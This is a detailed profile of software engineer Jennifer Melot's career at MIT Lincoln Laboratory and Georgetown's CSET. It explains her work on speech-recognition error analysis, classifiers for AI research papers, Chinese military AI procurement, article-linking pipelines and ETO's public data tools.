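# Jennifer Melot: career and technical work at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

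## Career as recorded in staff pages and author biographies

Jennifer Melot is a software engineer who worked on speech and language technology at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and then on data systems at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). There she became Technical Lead of the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), the center's public platform for datasets and web tools. She has since left CSET, and her one-paragraph biography on the center's website is now among its alumni pages. The biography is the fullest public account of her career but gives no dates, so the dates below come from papers, author notes, an archived staff list and a podcast.

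### CSET, ETO and their data

CSET is a policy research organization within Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. It studies the security implications of emerging technologies, mainly artificial intelligence, advanced computing and biotechnology, and writes for government officials and other decision-makers. It opened in January 2019, according to *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a CSET report on the Chinese military's purchases of AI equipment.

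CSET launched the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) in 2022. ETO's free tools let readers explore data for themselves, whereas the center's reports give them a finished analysis. The tools include a map of the world's research literature and a guide to the supply chain for advanced computer chips. ETO said in its launch post that it was built because plenty of information on emerging technology exists, but organizing it takes data science, software engineering and quality control that even large, rich organizations may lack.

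Policy researchers at CSET ask questions such as which country leads in AI research, and the answer depends on which papers they count. In *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, Murdick, Dunham and Melot (2020) compared three big databases of scholarly literature. The largest, Microsoft Academic Graph, held 90 percent of the AI papers they could find across all three, but it lacked more than 171,000 that the other two held. They also looked at when China, the European Union and the United States overtook one another in their share of the most-cited AI papers. The dates shifted by one to three years depending on the database, which is a large error for a claim about who is ahead. They advised combining the sources.

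By late 2024, CSET's merged academic corpus, its own database of scholarly articles, held more than 260 million publications from six sources, according to *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024). Combining the six sources is an engineering job that involves fetching each supplier's updates, working out which records describe the same article, choosing between conflicting details, and repeating the process when new data arrives. The corpus is one of nearly 60 datasets that CSET has ready for analysis, according to its *Who We Are*.

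Engineers do this kind of work with data pipelines, which are automated series of steps that fetch, check, change and store data. In her conference slides *Data Orchestration for Emerging Technology Analysis*, Melot (2024) listed CSET's steps for scholarly literature: bring in the data from vendors, link articles across sources, run classifiers, and group the articles into clusters.

A classifier is a model that labels a document as belonging to a subject or not. CSET's classifiers for scholarly papers read the title and abstract and decide, for instance, whether the paper is relevant to AI. Three numbers describe how well a classifier does this. Precision is the share of the labeled papers that deserve the label. Recall is the share of the deserving papers that the classifier finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

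F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020) measured the precision of an early CSET keyword search for AI papers at .76 and its recall at .43. About three in four of the papers it picked were right, but it missed more than half of the AI papers. Its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is .55. The ordinary average would be about .60, but the harmonic mean stays closer to the lower figure, so a method can't get a good F1 by doing well on one measure alone. For example, labeling every paper "AI" would give perfect recall, but a precision of only about .10 in a collection where a tenth of the papers concern AI.

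### MIT and Lincoln Laboratory

Melot holds an S.B. (bachelor of science) from MIT with a double major in computer science and linguistics. Both CSET and Airflow Summit's *Jennifer Melot*, a speaker biography for a 2024 software conference, list this degree. Neither gives a graduation year, so it's unclear whether Lincoln Laboratory was her first employer after MIT.

Melot worked in the Human Language Technology group, later renamed Artificial Intelligence Technology and Systems, at Lincoln Laboratory, a research center that MIT runs for the US Department of Defense. CSET mentions both names, but that doesn't establish whether she was still there when the name changed. Human language technology is software that handles speech and text, such as speech recognizers. According to CSET, she supported work for government sponsors on pronunciation modeling and feedback, data management and review,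 and the test and evaluation of language systems.

CSET names no projects or sponsors. Pronunciation feedback generally means software that identifies where a language learner's speech differs from a native speaker's, and a degree in computing and linguistics is an obvious preparation for working on it. The group remained interested in this area. The MIT Lincoln Laboratory biography of John Steinberg, an engineer who joined in 2018, mentions automated tools for learning foreign languages alongside work on speech-to-text and closed captioning. Nothing public connects Melot with Steinberg's projects, and the two may never have worked together.

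*Analysis of Factors Affecting System Performance in the ASpIRE Challenge* (Melot, Malyska and colleagues, 2015) examines what affected the error rates of speech recognizers in a government-sponsored contest. It appeared in the proceedings of a workshop held in Scottsdale, Arizona, on December 13–17, 2015, and is the earliest dated document known to place Melot at the laboratory. She was the first of its four authors, so she must have arrived some time before. Neither her arrival date nor her departure date is public.

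### Senior Software Engineer at CSET

The move to Georgetown can be dated a little better, because CSET itself is young. Melot can't have joined before January 2019, when the center opened, and she was there by February 17, 2020, when Dunham and colleagues posted their preprint with CSET as the affiliation of all three. (The first page of the preprint also carries the date December 1, 2021. That is not when they submitted it; the typesetting software probably filled it in when the server rebuilt the file.)

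Melot seems more likely to have joined CSET in 2019 than in the first weeks of 2020. She and her two coauthors downloaded data for the paper on January 28, 2020, and they mention a keyword list that "we" developed in early spring 2019. That "we" may include other CSET colleagues, so it is weak evidence that Melot was there that spring. But a paper with several trained models and a comparison against a publisher's method usually takes more than a few weeks.

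Her title at that point is unknown. Neither the February preprint nor the policy brief that the same three people published in June 2020 includes her job title. "Senior software engineer" first appears in a dated document in October 2021, in the author note of the report by Fedasiuk and colleagues. CSET used the same title on its team page of January 22, 2022. She may have held it from her first day, or CSET may have promoted her to it. The alumni biography lists only this title and the later one, which is consistent with her having started as a senior software engineer, but short biographies often omit earlier titles.

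Melot's duties at CSET are clearer than the dates. As Senior Software Engineer, she belonged to the data team, where she automated and scaled data pipelines and designed and implemented user interfaces. Automation here means that a scheduled program, rather than an analyst, reruns the steps that keep a table current. Scaling means that the steps still finish as the tables grow, and by Melot's account CSET's tables often run from hundreds of millions of records into the billions. Policy analysts and website visitors use the interfaces to look things up. Many employers would give pipeline and interface work to different people, but CSET's engineering staff was small enough for one person to do both. Melot recalled on a 2024 slide that data engineering there had begun as a "team of 1", without naming the person.

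### Technical Lead of ETO

Melot became Technical Lead of ETO between January 2022 and 2024. CSET has not published the exact date. ETO launched in 2022, so that year is the natural earliest guess, although someone must have done the technical work before the launch and may already have held the title.

The earliest dated use of the new title is from Airflow Summit 2024, where Melot (2024) spoke as Technical Lead at CSET. The conference is for users of Airflow, the open-source software that schedules and monitors data pipelines. In December 2024, Aiken and colleagues identified her more specifically as technical lead of ETO. The last dated use is from February 28, 2025, in *Harnessing Airflow for Data-Driven Policy Research at CSET with Jennifer Melot* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Data Flowcast about the center's pipelines.

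The job combined management with hands-on engineering. Airflow Summit describes her as "managing a small engineering team and building data pipelines and web applications". Her own slide lists one software engineer and the Technical Lead as responsible for pipelines and web applications, within a data team of about 14. The new duties look mostly like a continuation of her earlier work building pipelines and interfaces, but the later biographies add responsibility for other engineers and for a named public product.

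### Who held the neighboring posts

Catherine Aiken, not Melot, was Director of Data Science and Research, a separate and more senior-sounding post that is easy to confuse with Technical Lead. According to CSET's *Catherine Aiken*, she is a political scientist with a doctorate from the University of Maryland who first joined the center as its survey specialist. The January 2022 team page already listed Aiken as director when Melot was still a Senior Software Engineer, so the two posts coexisted throughout Melot's time as lead. The December 2024 brief lists both women among its four authors, each with her own title. Dewey Murdick, Melot's co-author on both 2020 papers, was the center's founding Director of Data Science before Aiken's time and was director of CSET as a whole by January 2022.

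CSET's page *Zachary Arnold* lists the duties of ETO's Project Lead as product strategy, research, analytic writing, and outreach to users. In December 2024, Arnold's title was analytic lead. Melot was therefore not the sole head of ETO. Her title covered the engineering, and the word "lead" in it is not enough reason to credit her with ETO's choice of subjects or its published analysis. Arnold, too, is now among CSET's alumni.

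### Departure

Melot left CSET after the February 2025 podcast, or at the earliest shortly before it, if the episode was released some time after it was recorded. CSET's *Our Team* page no longer listed her in 2026. It still listed Aiken as Director of Data Science and Research, and it included a senior software engineer who works on ETO, but nobody with the title of Technical Lead. A few web searches found neither a dated notice of Melot's departure nor a later job.

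### How far the biographies go

These short texts are good evidence for Melot's titles, their order and her general duties. The CSET and Airflow Summit biographies agree wherever they overlap, and the author notes match them. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent sources, because speakers and staff commonly supply their own biographies and reuse the wording. Still, an employer is unlikely to get a title wrong on its own website and in its own reports.

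Staff pages and author biographies are poor evidence for who did what. CSET's alumni page for Melot lists related work, including an interactive map of a Chinese cybersecurity campus, a catalog of AI education programs and several of ETO's tools, but doesn't state what she contributed to any of them. Author notes have the same limit. The four people who signed the December 2024 brief were a director of data science and research, an NLP engineer (a specialist in software that processes text), a technical lead and an analytic lead. Melot may well have been responsible for the pipelines, as those titles suggest, but the author notes alone don't establish it.

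## Research papers from 2015 to 2024

Melot studied the errors of speech recognizers at Lincoln Laboratory. At CSET, she co-wrote work on identifying documents about a given technology, first research papers and later Chinese military contracts.

### Speech recognition in echoing rooms

ASpIRE (Automatic Speech recognition In Reverberant Environments) was a contest that Mary Harper created and managed at IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Contestants trained their recognizers on recorded telephone conversations, then had to transcribe conversations that microphones had picked up from around seven rooms in an office suite. The mismatch was deliberate, since real recordings rarely resemble the training data.

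The score was the word error rate (WER), which compares a system's transcript with a correct one:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. If someone says "please send the report today" and the system writes "please lend report today", one of the five words is wrong and one is missing, so the WER is 40 percent. Extra words count too, so the rate can exceed 100 percent.

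Five teams entered twelve single-microphone systems, which had error rates of 43.9 to 54.7 percent using 2015 technology. Melot and colleagues investigated which recording conditions increased errors. They had information that the contestants lacked, including floor plans, the positions and angles of talkers and microphones, and the correct transcripts.

The researchers began with an analysis of variance, which tests whether averages differ between groups by more than chance would explain. The room and the microphone each had an effect. They also had a joint effect, which the researchers took as a sign that a microphone's position mattered as well as its sound quality. The talker's position had no effect by itself, but it did in combination with the room and microphone, which suggested that distance mattered.

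To study distance more directly, they estimated how much the sound weakened between mouth and microphone. They added the loss from distance, the loss when the talker faced away (up to 10 decibels), and the loss when a directional microphone pointed elsewhere. Across the twelve systems, this total had a rank correlation with WER of .33 to .42, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The microphone's direction alone had no significant relation to errors, although some microphones were strongly directional, so carefully varying the angles in the next contest might not be worth the work.

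The ratio of the power during speech to the power during noise alone predicted word error rate (WER) better than the distance measure did, with correlations between -.57 and -.71. The background noise level by itself predicted almost nothing. For the best system, a simple model with this ratio accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in errors, and adding the distance measure raised that only to about 48 percent.

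Speech detection means deciding which stretches of a recording contain speech. Melot and colleagues cut the audio into one-millisecond pieces and checked each system's output against the correct transcript. The five systems with the lowest word error rates missed speech in 13 to 15 percent of the pieces, and the other seven in 19 to 21 percent. False alarms were rare in all twelve systems. Melot and colleagues suggested that the contestants work on detection, but didn't claim that poor detection caused the word errors.

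That caution was right for two reasons. First, the researchers inferred detection from the timing of the words in each system's transcript, so a system that left out a word could score worse on both measures. Second, the five better systems came from three teams and the seven worse ones from the other two, so the comparison covers very few independent designs. The paper also mistakenly recommends better detection at high ratios of speech to noise, although its own correlations show that detection was worse at low ones.

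### Finding AI papers

Melot's first dated work at CSET also compared error rates, this time of methods for finding AI papers. The usual method was a keyword list. CSET's 2019 list had about a hundred terms, such as "deep learning", "support vector machine" and "self driving car". Such lists become outdated as researchers change their vocabulary. CSET's list lacked "transformer" and "language model", which both soon became central to the field. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023), a later CSET brief, added that technical abstracts often contain only obscure terms that nobody would think to list.

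Dunham and colleagues replaced the list with existing labels. Researchers who post papers to arXiv, an online repository, tag them with subjects such as robotics or computer vision, and volunteer moderators correct the tags. The team treated these tags as expert judgments. They further trained SciBERT, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI had trained on scientific text, to predict the tags from a paper's text. A paper counted as relevant to AI if it belonged to any of several subjects, including machine learning, language processing and multiagent systems (programs or robots that interact). The team could then run the model on papers from other databases, which lack these tags.

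This approach defined AI as whatever arXiv's authors and moderators treated as AI, so nobody at CSET had to write a definition. CSET could update the definition by retraining on newer papers, but the definition also reflected arXiv's habits and gaps.

The team compared three methods on arXiv papers, including the keyword list and its adaptation of a method from the publisher Elsevier that uses machine learning to weight each keyword.

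| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | .76 | .43 | .55 |
| Adapted Elsevier method | .74 | .49 | .59 |
| SciBERT | .83 | .85 | .84 |

These figures come from the version of February 2020, whose overview gives the Elsevier method an F1 of .66 instead of .59. The arithmetic supports the lower number:

F1 = 2 × .74 × .49 / (.74 + .49) = .7252 / 1.23 = .59

Dunham and colleagues posted the later version in May 2020, and its abstract gives the same precision (.83) and recall (.85) for SciBERT.

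SciBERT's advantage was mostly in recall, which was about twice that of the keyword list. But the comparison favored SciBERT, because it was trained on arXiv's tags and then scored against them. The keyword list and Elsevier's method were not designed to reproduce those tags, so some of their apparent errors may reflect a different but reasonable definition of AI.

In the June 2020 policy brief, Murdick and colleagues reported that SciBERT's F1 was 88 percent better than the alternatives on papers from 2010 to 2014, but only 47 percent better on papers from 2015 to 2019. This narrowing is roughly what one would expect if a list from 2019 fits the language of its own time best, but the comparison also includes Elsevier's method, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the list's age.

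#### The test outside arXiv

CSET mainly wanted to label papers outside arXiv, where it had less evidence that the models worked. The February version applied them to Web of Science, a large commercial database of scholarly literature. Web of Science had no labels to check the results against, so Dunham and colleagues couldn't calculate precision or recall and instead checked whether the results looked plausible. The robotics model marked 98 to 99 percent of the papers in three robotics journals, and the language-processing model marked a similar share of the papers from three language-processing conferences, while the models marked almost no papers in microbiology.

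A check like this would expose a model that had failed completely. It is a much weaker test of performance on journals that mix AI papers with others, where a classifier is most useful. The model for multiagent systems marked 39 percent of papers in information and library science as relevant, which looks wrong because multiagent systems are a small specialty.

AI papers are also rarer outside arXiv, which lowers precision even if the model's error rates stay the same. About one in ten papers in the arXiv data was on AI. In a collection of 1,000 papers with that share, SciBERT would correctly label 85 of the 100 AI papers and wrongly label about 17 of the other 900 as AI. If only 50 of the 1,000 were on AI, the same error rates would give about 42 correct AI labels and 18 wrong ones, and precision would fall from .83 to about .70. The real drop could be smaller, since many of the papers outside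 arXiv are in subjects like microbiology that are easy to reject.

The team wanted to find AI research in fields "from agriculture to medicine", but arXiv barely covers some of these subjects, so the models were trained on few examples from them. The team left out the Web of Science categories that were unlikely to overlap with arXiv's and proposed using citations to extend the search. A count from these models could therefore easily miss a good deal of medical AI research.

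They called labeling papers by hand the obvious remedy for the lack of ground truth, though it would have required them to define AI, which they had avoided doing. *An Ensemble Approach for Research Article Identification* (2023), which cites their paper, used hand labels for 4,000 articles and combined SciBERT with keywords and the databases' own subject categories.

#### What the choice of method changed

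The May version added two databases, Dimensions and Microsoft Academic Graph. For the June brief, Murdick and colleagues applied all three methods to the combined literature since 2010. SciBERT identified 1.73 million AI articles, Elsevier's method 1.42 million and the keywords 1.08 million. Only 504,000 articles appeared in all three sets, about 19 percent of the articles that appeared in any of them. Among the most-cited articles, the overlap was higher, but still only 32 percent.

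The definition of AI affected claims about national competition. By the SciBERT count, China overtook the United States in its share of the most-cited AI papers in 2018. The Allen Institute for AI had projected that this would happen in 2025. The two groups defined AI differently, but they also differed in how they assigned papers to countries and handled ties in citation counts, so the definitions can't explain the whole seven-year gap.

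The date also depended on the branch of AI. China passed the United States in computer vision in 2017 and in robotics in 2019, but hadn't done so in language processing by the time the data ended. A single date for "AI" doesn't show that difference, which is probably the brief's most useful finding for a policymaker.

#### The move to SPECTER

CSET later replaced SciBERT with SPECTER, another language model for scientific papers, and trained it on arXiv's tags in the same way. Schoeberl and colleagues reported precision of .89, recall of .87 and F1 of .88. The new classifier found 81 percent of papers from leading AI conferences, compared with 50 percent for a keyword search, although many of those papers were in the classifier's training data.

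The improvement over SciBERT is smaller than it looks. The brief's figures for the older model exactly match those from 2020, so they probably come from the older test. About 16 percent of the papers in the new test set were on AI, up from about 10 percent, which would raise the old model's precision to about .89 even with the same error rates. This change doesn't affect the rise in recall from .85 to .87, but that rise is modest. Easier maintenance may have been reason enough to switch, and Schoeberl and colleagues described the new model as more efficient.

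### Cybersecurity, language models and chips

In December 2024, Melot, Aiken and colleagues added three topics to the ones CSET could already identify. For cybersecurity, they used the existing method, based on SPECTER and arXiv tags. No single arXiv tag matches the development of large language models (LLMs) or the design and fabrication of chips, so they used an LLM, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, for those two topics.

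They first prompted Gemini to summarize a paper's title and abstract in one sentence covering its motivation, problem and methods. They then prompted it to use that summary to classify the paper as relevant to LLM development, to chips, or to neither. The summary presumably helped by leaving out passing mentions, such as the name of a language model in a biology abstract.

Gemini needed no training examples for this. The team labeled a small set of papers while writing the prompts and a larger random sample to test the results, far less labeling than a trained classifier would have required. They then ran the methods on the English-language papers in CSET's merged corpus. The counts below are for papers published since 2010.

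| Topic | Papers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 507,828 | .80 | .75 | .77 |
| LLM development | 58,764 | .88 | 1.0 | .93 |
| Chip design and fabrication | 1,198,381 | .86 | .73 | .79 |

For chips, the prompts did about as well as the trained classifier did for cybersecurity, with much less preparation. But the topics differ, so this doesn't show which method is better. The perfect recall for LLM papers may also be unreliable, because such papers are a tiny part of the corpus and a random sample may have contained very few of them. The brief doesn't give the sample's size. In a sample with ten relevant papers, missing just one would lower recall from 1.0 to .90.

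The table counts *labeled* papers, so its figures need some correction before anyone uses them as totals. For chips, a precision of .86 means that about 1.03 million of the labels are right. If those are 73 percent of all the relevant papers, the true total is closer to 1.41 million. Comparisons between countries would still be valid if the method missed the same share of each country's papers, but the brief includes no test of this.

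The brief also describes a way to score papers against 1,108 fields of study, from broad ones like biology to specialties like differential privacy. The team represented each field by the text of its Wikipedia page and the sources cited there. They converted the fields and papers into vectors and scored each pair by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The highest-scoring fields became a paper's "top fields".

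They tested these scores less strictly than the topic labels, by checking that related fields such as business and economics came out close together. They also warned that scores aren't comparable across fields, so if one paper's top field is biology and another's is computer science, the two may not be equally relevant to their respective fields.

CSET also tested LLMs as labelers in other work. *AI on AI* (2024) describes experiments that used GPT chatbots instead of expert annotators to label AI papers and checked the results against arXiv's labels. By then a general-purpose model given instructions could do a task that had required a specially trained SciBERT in 2020, so the 2020 classifier is now mostly of historical interest.

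### Chinese military contracts

"Harnessed Lightning", from October 2021, is the only one of these works that studies purchases instead of papers. Its title page and CSET's *Deconstructing China's Vision for the Future of Warfare* both list Melot as an author of "Harnessed Lightning".

Fedasiuk and colleagues worked from 66,207 procurement notices that the Chinese military and state-owned defense companies published between the end of March and the start of December 2020. Of these, 18,354 were public awards of equipment contracts. The team searched the contract names for 14 keywords, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", and found 523 matches. They then removed 180 that had little to do with AI, such as military education contracts that matched "learning". That left 343 contracts, or 1.9 percent of the public awards.

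About a third of the 343 contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, mostly aircraft. Sorting the contracts by use required much judgment. The team checked their sorting with Elicit, an AI research assistant, and its results differed from their first attempt about half the time, according to a newsletter item in CSET's *IBM Watson Leaves China in Defeat*.

The main finding was that the Chinese military was already buying AI, mostly from private companies, and probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on it. Only 8 percent of the 273 suppliers were on US export control or sanctions lists. The spending figure is less certain than the list of suppliers because almost all of it is extrapolated. Fedasiuk and colleagues multiplied an equipment budget of about $86 billion by 1.9 percent, AI's share of the number of contracts, which assumes that AI contracts are about as large as others.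 The 205 AI contracts with a published price averaged $240,000, or about $49 million in total. They presented the $1.6 billion as a minimum because the most expensive projects are likely to be secret. CSET published the raw contract data so that others could check the work.

### Melot's share of the work

None of these papers describes what Melot did. The ASpIRE paper is the best evidence of a leading role, because Melot is its first author, and the first author of an engineering paper has usually done most of the analysis and writing. But the paper has three other authors, and according to the acknowledgments, Harper commented on drafts.

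Melot was never the first author at CSET. Dunham is first author of the 2020 preprint and Murdick of the policy brief, which suggests that Dunham led the technical work and Murdick the policy argument. The author order doesn't show what Melot contributed. A note on the preprint's first page credits two more people, Yang and Tiwari, with parts of the work. Dunham was also an author of the 2023 brief on the newer classifier, but Melot wasn't, so that classifier shouldn't be described as hers.

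The job titles in "Harnessed Lightning" are a stronger hint of who did what. Fedasiuk was a research analyst, Melot a software engineer and Murphy CSET's translation manager. Melot probably searched and organized the 66,000 notices, but that is a guess based on her title. She shares responsibility for the report, since all three accepted responsibility for any errors. However, her name on it doesn't show who wrote the passages on export controls or Chinese strategy, so it would be unsafe to quote them as her personal views.

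## Code, documentation and public tools

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) credits contributors to its datasets and tools by job, so its credits are better evidence of Melot's work than the bylines on CSET's papers. ETO's *Documentation* for CSET's Merged Academic Corpus lists Melot under article linkage, metadata merge, data orchestration and documentation. Article linkage matches records that describe the same article, and the metadata merge resolves conflicts between their details. Data orchestration means scheduling all these steps, which CSET does with Airflow.

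Melot is the only person ETO credits with orchestration. She shares credit for linkage with Katherine Quinn and Ilya Rahkovsky, and for the metadata merge with Quinn, Rahkovsky, James Dunham and Rebecca Gelles. ETO lists contributors alphabetically and notes that nearly everyone on the data team contributed something, so the list doesn't show who did the most.

### The corpus

The corpus has grown to over 280 million articles, a term CSET uses loosely to include books. It now has five sources, down from six in late 2024. The Lens is a commercial database. The other four are free: arXiv, Papers with Code (machine learning papers and related resources), and two very large general databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. Pipelines add new data every week, though some suppliers update only quarterly. CSET can't release the raw corpus because of its licenses.

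About half of the article records have no abstract, a fifth have no authors, and a quarter have no venue, such as a journal or conference. These gaps inconvenience readers, and they also cause linking errors because CSET needs abstracts and author names to recognize duplicates.

### How CSET links articles

CSET's code for this is public. CSET lists it among the popular repositories on its GitHub page, and the repository's description, CSET's *Article Linking*, gives much the same procedure as ETO's documentation:

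1. Normalize the text. CSET strips accents, punctuation, HTML tags, numbers and spaces from titles and abstracts, so that small differences in formatting don't matter. It also cleans up authors' last names.
2. Set aside any title, abstract or DOI that occurs more than 10 times. (A DOI is a permanent code that identifies a publication.) Such values tend to be short or generic, like the title "Editorial", and would cause many false matches.
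3. Look for records that share a title, abstract, list of references or DOI. One match isn't enough. The records must also share another of those four, or the publication year, or the authors' last names. Empty fields don't count as matches.

ETO describes the second step as setting aside the whole article, but in the repository's description, only the repeated title, abstract or DOI is set aside. In that version, an article called "Editorial" could still match another record on its DOI and year.

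Three invented records show how the rules work:

| Record | Source | Title | Year | Last names | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | arXiv | Multi-Robot Safety in Homes | 2021 | Okafor, Lindqvist | none |
| B | OpenAlex | Multi Robot Safety in Homes | 2022 | Okafor, Lindqvist | 10.0000/home.17 |
| C | The Lens | Keeping Teams of Household Robots Safe | 2023 | Okafor, Lindqvist | 10.0000/home.17 |

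A and B have the same title once the hyphen and spaces are gone, and the same last names, so they match despite the different years. B and C match on DOI and last names. A and C share only the last names, which isn't enough for a match, but both match B. CSET gives one identifier to a set of matched records, so all three should count as one article.

If The Lens had no author names for C, C would share only a DOI with B, and CSET would count the paper twice. The rules can also merge two different reports. CSET strips numbers from titles, so "Progress Report 2021" and "Progress Report 2022" would count as one paper if the same people wrote both.

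ETO's documentation includes another rule, which the repository's description omits, for nearly identical texts. It uses simhash, which turns a text into a short string of ones and zeros called a fingerprint. The program cuts the joined title and abstract into overlapping pieces of three characters, so "robots" gives "rob", "obo", "bot" and "ots". Each piece has its own string of ones and zeros, and the fingerprint takes the more common digit at each position. Changing one letter of an abstract affects only a few pieces, so the fingerprint hardly changes. CSET treats two records as duplicates if their fingerprints differ in at most two places and they have the same year. This should match records that differ only by a corrected typo, which an exact comparison would miss.

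According to the repository's description, CSET also accepts the suppliers' own links between databases, a rule that ETO's documentation omits. Both texts summarize the code, so neither omission necessarily means that CSET has dropped a rule.

CSET chose its method for finding duplicates by testing variants on hand-checked pairs of records, including pairs that looked alike but were different articles. This is the right kind of test, because a method can easily catch more duplicates if it also merges different articles. ETO's documentation doesn't give the error rates, so outsiders can't tell how many duplicates remain.

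### Merged IDs and merged details

CSET gives each set of matched records a single identifier, called a merged ID, which it sometimes replaces when new data arrives. Suppose records A and C were in the corpus before B. Nothing connected them, so they had separate merged IDs, say 501 and 502. When B arrives and links them, CSET gives all three a new ID, 503. If a fourth record joins later, the set keeps 503 because it hasn't lost any records. If The Lens then deletes C, the remaining records get a new ID, 504.

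Later steps need the new ID because they work on the merged article. Running a classifier on hundreds of millions of articles takes time, so an obvious shortcut is to run it only on merged IDs that have no label yet. If the set kept ID 503 after losing C, it could keep a label based on C's title. With a new ID, the set is treated as a new article and gets a new label.

CSET intends the rules to keep later results current however its engineers build the later steps, but there seems to be one exception. A record that joins a set may bring a newer title or abstract without changing the merged ID, so a later step would have to compare the text as well as the IDs to detect the change.

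The rules also make merged IDs poor permanent references. Some of the IDs an analyst saved last year may no longer exist. CSET keeps a table that pairs each merged ID with the suppliers' own IDs, which are probably safer to save.

After CSET links the records, it has to choose between conflicting details. ETO takes the title and abstract from the most recently published record but the year from the earliest. The invented paper would have C's title and A's year, a combination that appears in none of the three records. Using the earliest year makes sense if the aim is to date research by its first appearance. The rule for venues is cruder. When sources give different names, ETO uses the one that comes last in dictionary order, which it calls a semi-arbitrary choice.

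### The AI safety classifier

Much of what ETO publishes about research depends on this linking, including its count of articles on AI safety. That count comes from a classifier ETO developed for its Research Almanac, a dashboard of research trends launched in May 2023.

No authoritative list of AI safety research existed, so ETO wrote its own definition with CSET's subject experts and revised it as staff tested it on articles. The definition covers robustness, unwanted bias, explainability, value alignment and systems that pursue a badly specified goal. ETO staff then read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labeled each as relevant or not. Other CSET researchers independently labeled 256 of these, and their labels matched ETO's 75 percent of the time.

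That 75 percent agreement is modest, and some of it is probably luck, since two people who each marked half of the articles at random would agree about 50 percent of the time. People working from the same definition still disagreed about one article in four, and a classifier trained on their labels can't resolve those disagreements.

To supplement the hand labels used to train the classifier, the team wrote 83 rough rules. Of these, 69 checked for features such as keywords, text patterns and dates, and 14 used groups of articles with similar wording. Software combined the rules' outputs into provisional labels, including labels for another 15,000 AI articles that nobody had read. The team then trained the final model, a logistic regression, on the provisional labels. This method, called weak supervision, is useful because a rule takes minutes to write but can label thousands of articles.

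On articles held back for checking, the classifier had a precision of 73.1 percent, a recall of 79.8 percent and an F1 of 76.3 percent. For every 100 real safety articles, it would find about 80 and wrongly add about 29 others, so more than a quarter of its list would be wrong. The total of about 109 is close to the right number only because the wrong additions partly offset the articles it misses.

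Precision may be lower in practice because some of the hand-labeled articles came from conferences and workshops chosen for their relevance to safety, and safety research is rarer in the AI literature as a whole. The check also used few articles. ETO held back 15 percent of its data for it, which would be roughly 420 hand-labeled articles if the split was even.

ETO credits Dunham and Christian Schoeberl, not Melot, with developing classifiers for the corpus. The credits also don't connect her with the definition of AI safety, so that definition isn't evidence of her own view of the field.

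Melot built the Emerging Technology Overlay for OpenAlex, which ETO first released in April 2024. The dataset makes public CSET's labels for AI, AI safety, cybersecurity, chips and other subjects, matched to the articles in OpenAlex. ETO's *Documentation* for the Overlay credits Melot alone with the concept, design and engineering, and her colleagues with the classifiers.

The Overlay's labels can be true, false or null. Null means CSET didn't run the model on an article, for instance because it had no English title or abstract. A user who treated null as false would wrongly count every such article as unrelated to AI.

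### How errors in the corpus affect counts of safety research

ETO counted 11,829 English-language AI safety articles with an author at an American organization for 2019 to 2024, or 21 percent of the world total. It counted 6,772 with an author at a Chinese organization, or 12 percent. Errors in the corpus can distort such figures even if the classifier is perfect.

Missed duplicates inflate publication counts. If CSET had counted one in twenty American articles twice, its count of 11,829 would represent only about 11,270 papers. Duplicates may be especially common in AI research, because researchers often post a preprint and later publish the paper under a different title. A missed duplicate can also split a paper's citations between two records, making it look less influential. Each country's share of the total would hardly change if missed duplicates were equally common in every country,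 but nobody has shown that they are.

Incomplete recent years have the opposite effect. ETO warns that the latest two years may be missing a significant number of articles, because suppliers take time to add them. If the world published 1,000 safety papers one year and 1,300 the next, but the corpus had received only 75 percent of the second year's papers, the count would fall to 975 and a growing field would seem to be shrinking. In *Country AI Activity Metrics*, a downloadable dataset of yearly counts, ETO marks the years it considers incomplete, so users who check the marks can avoid this mistake.

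In *Still a drop in the bucket*, ETO used data through the end of 2023 and reported an especially large rise in safety research that year. Late-arriving articles can't explain the rise, because they would have made it look smaller. ETO also found that safety was still a tiny part of AI research, and a few percent of missed duplicates wouldn't change that.

The missing Chinese journals are a more serious problem for comparing countries. Many journals are available only in China, and ETO, like many organizations outside the country, has lost access to sources that once covered them better. The Almanac also leaves out any article without an English title or abstract. China's 12 percent is therefore its share of the English-language safety research that ETO can access, and its share of all safety research could be considerably higher. Better translation wouldn't fill the gap, because CSET doesn't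 have the missing articles.

### The public tools

Melot's staff page lists four ETO tools, and three of them have detailed credits:

- The Country Activity Tracker compares countries' AI research, patents and private investment. ETO names Melot as its only engineer and as one of several people responsible for its concept, design, documentation and maintenance.
- The Supply Chain Explorer shows the materials, tools, companies and countries involved in making advanced chips, and doesn't use the corpus. ETO credits its design and engineering to Melot, Zachary Arnold, Neha Singh and Brian Love.
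- The Research Almanac charts the growth of research by subject, country and organization. According to ETO, Melot and Love did the engineering and maintenance, and Melot also shared in the concept and design.
- ORCA tracks the use and upkeep of open-source software in research, partly with data from the corpus. Its CSET page, *ETO Open-source software Research and Community Activity (ORCA)* (2023), names Arnold and Melot as the authors without dividing the work between them.

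ETO also credits Melot, Singh and Love with the original interface of the Map of Science, which sorts the corpus into nearly 92,000 groups of related articles. Quinn and Gelles maintain the groups.

The Country Activity Tracker's credits list Melot as the builder of the whole public tool, while her staff biography mentions only "user interface design and implementation". She also shares credit for the concept and design of some tools, which indicates that she helped decide what they did as well as how they worked.

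### AGORA

Melot also co-wrote *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024), a paper on ETO's archive of AI laws and policies. It appeared in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society. She is fifth of its eleven authors, who came from ETO and Purdue University.

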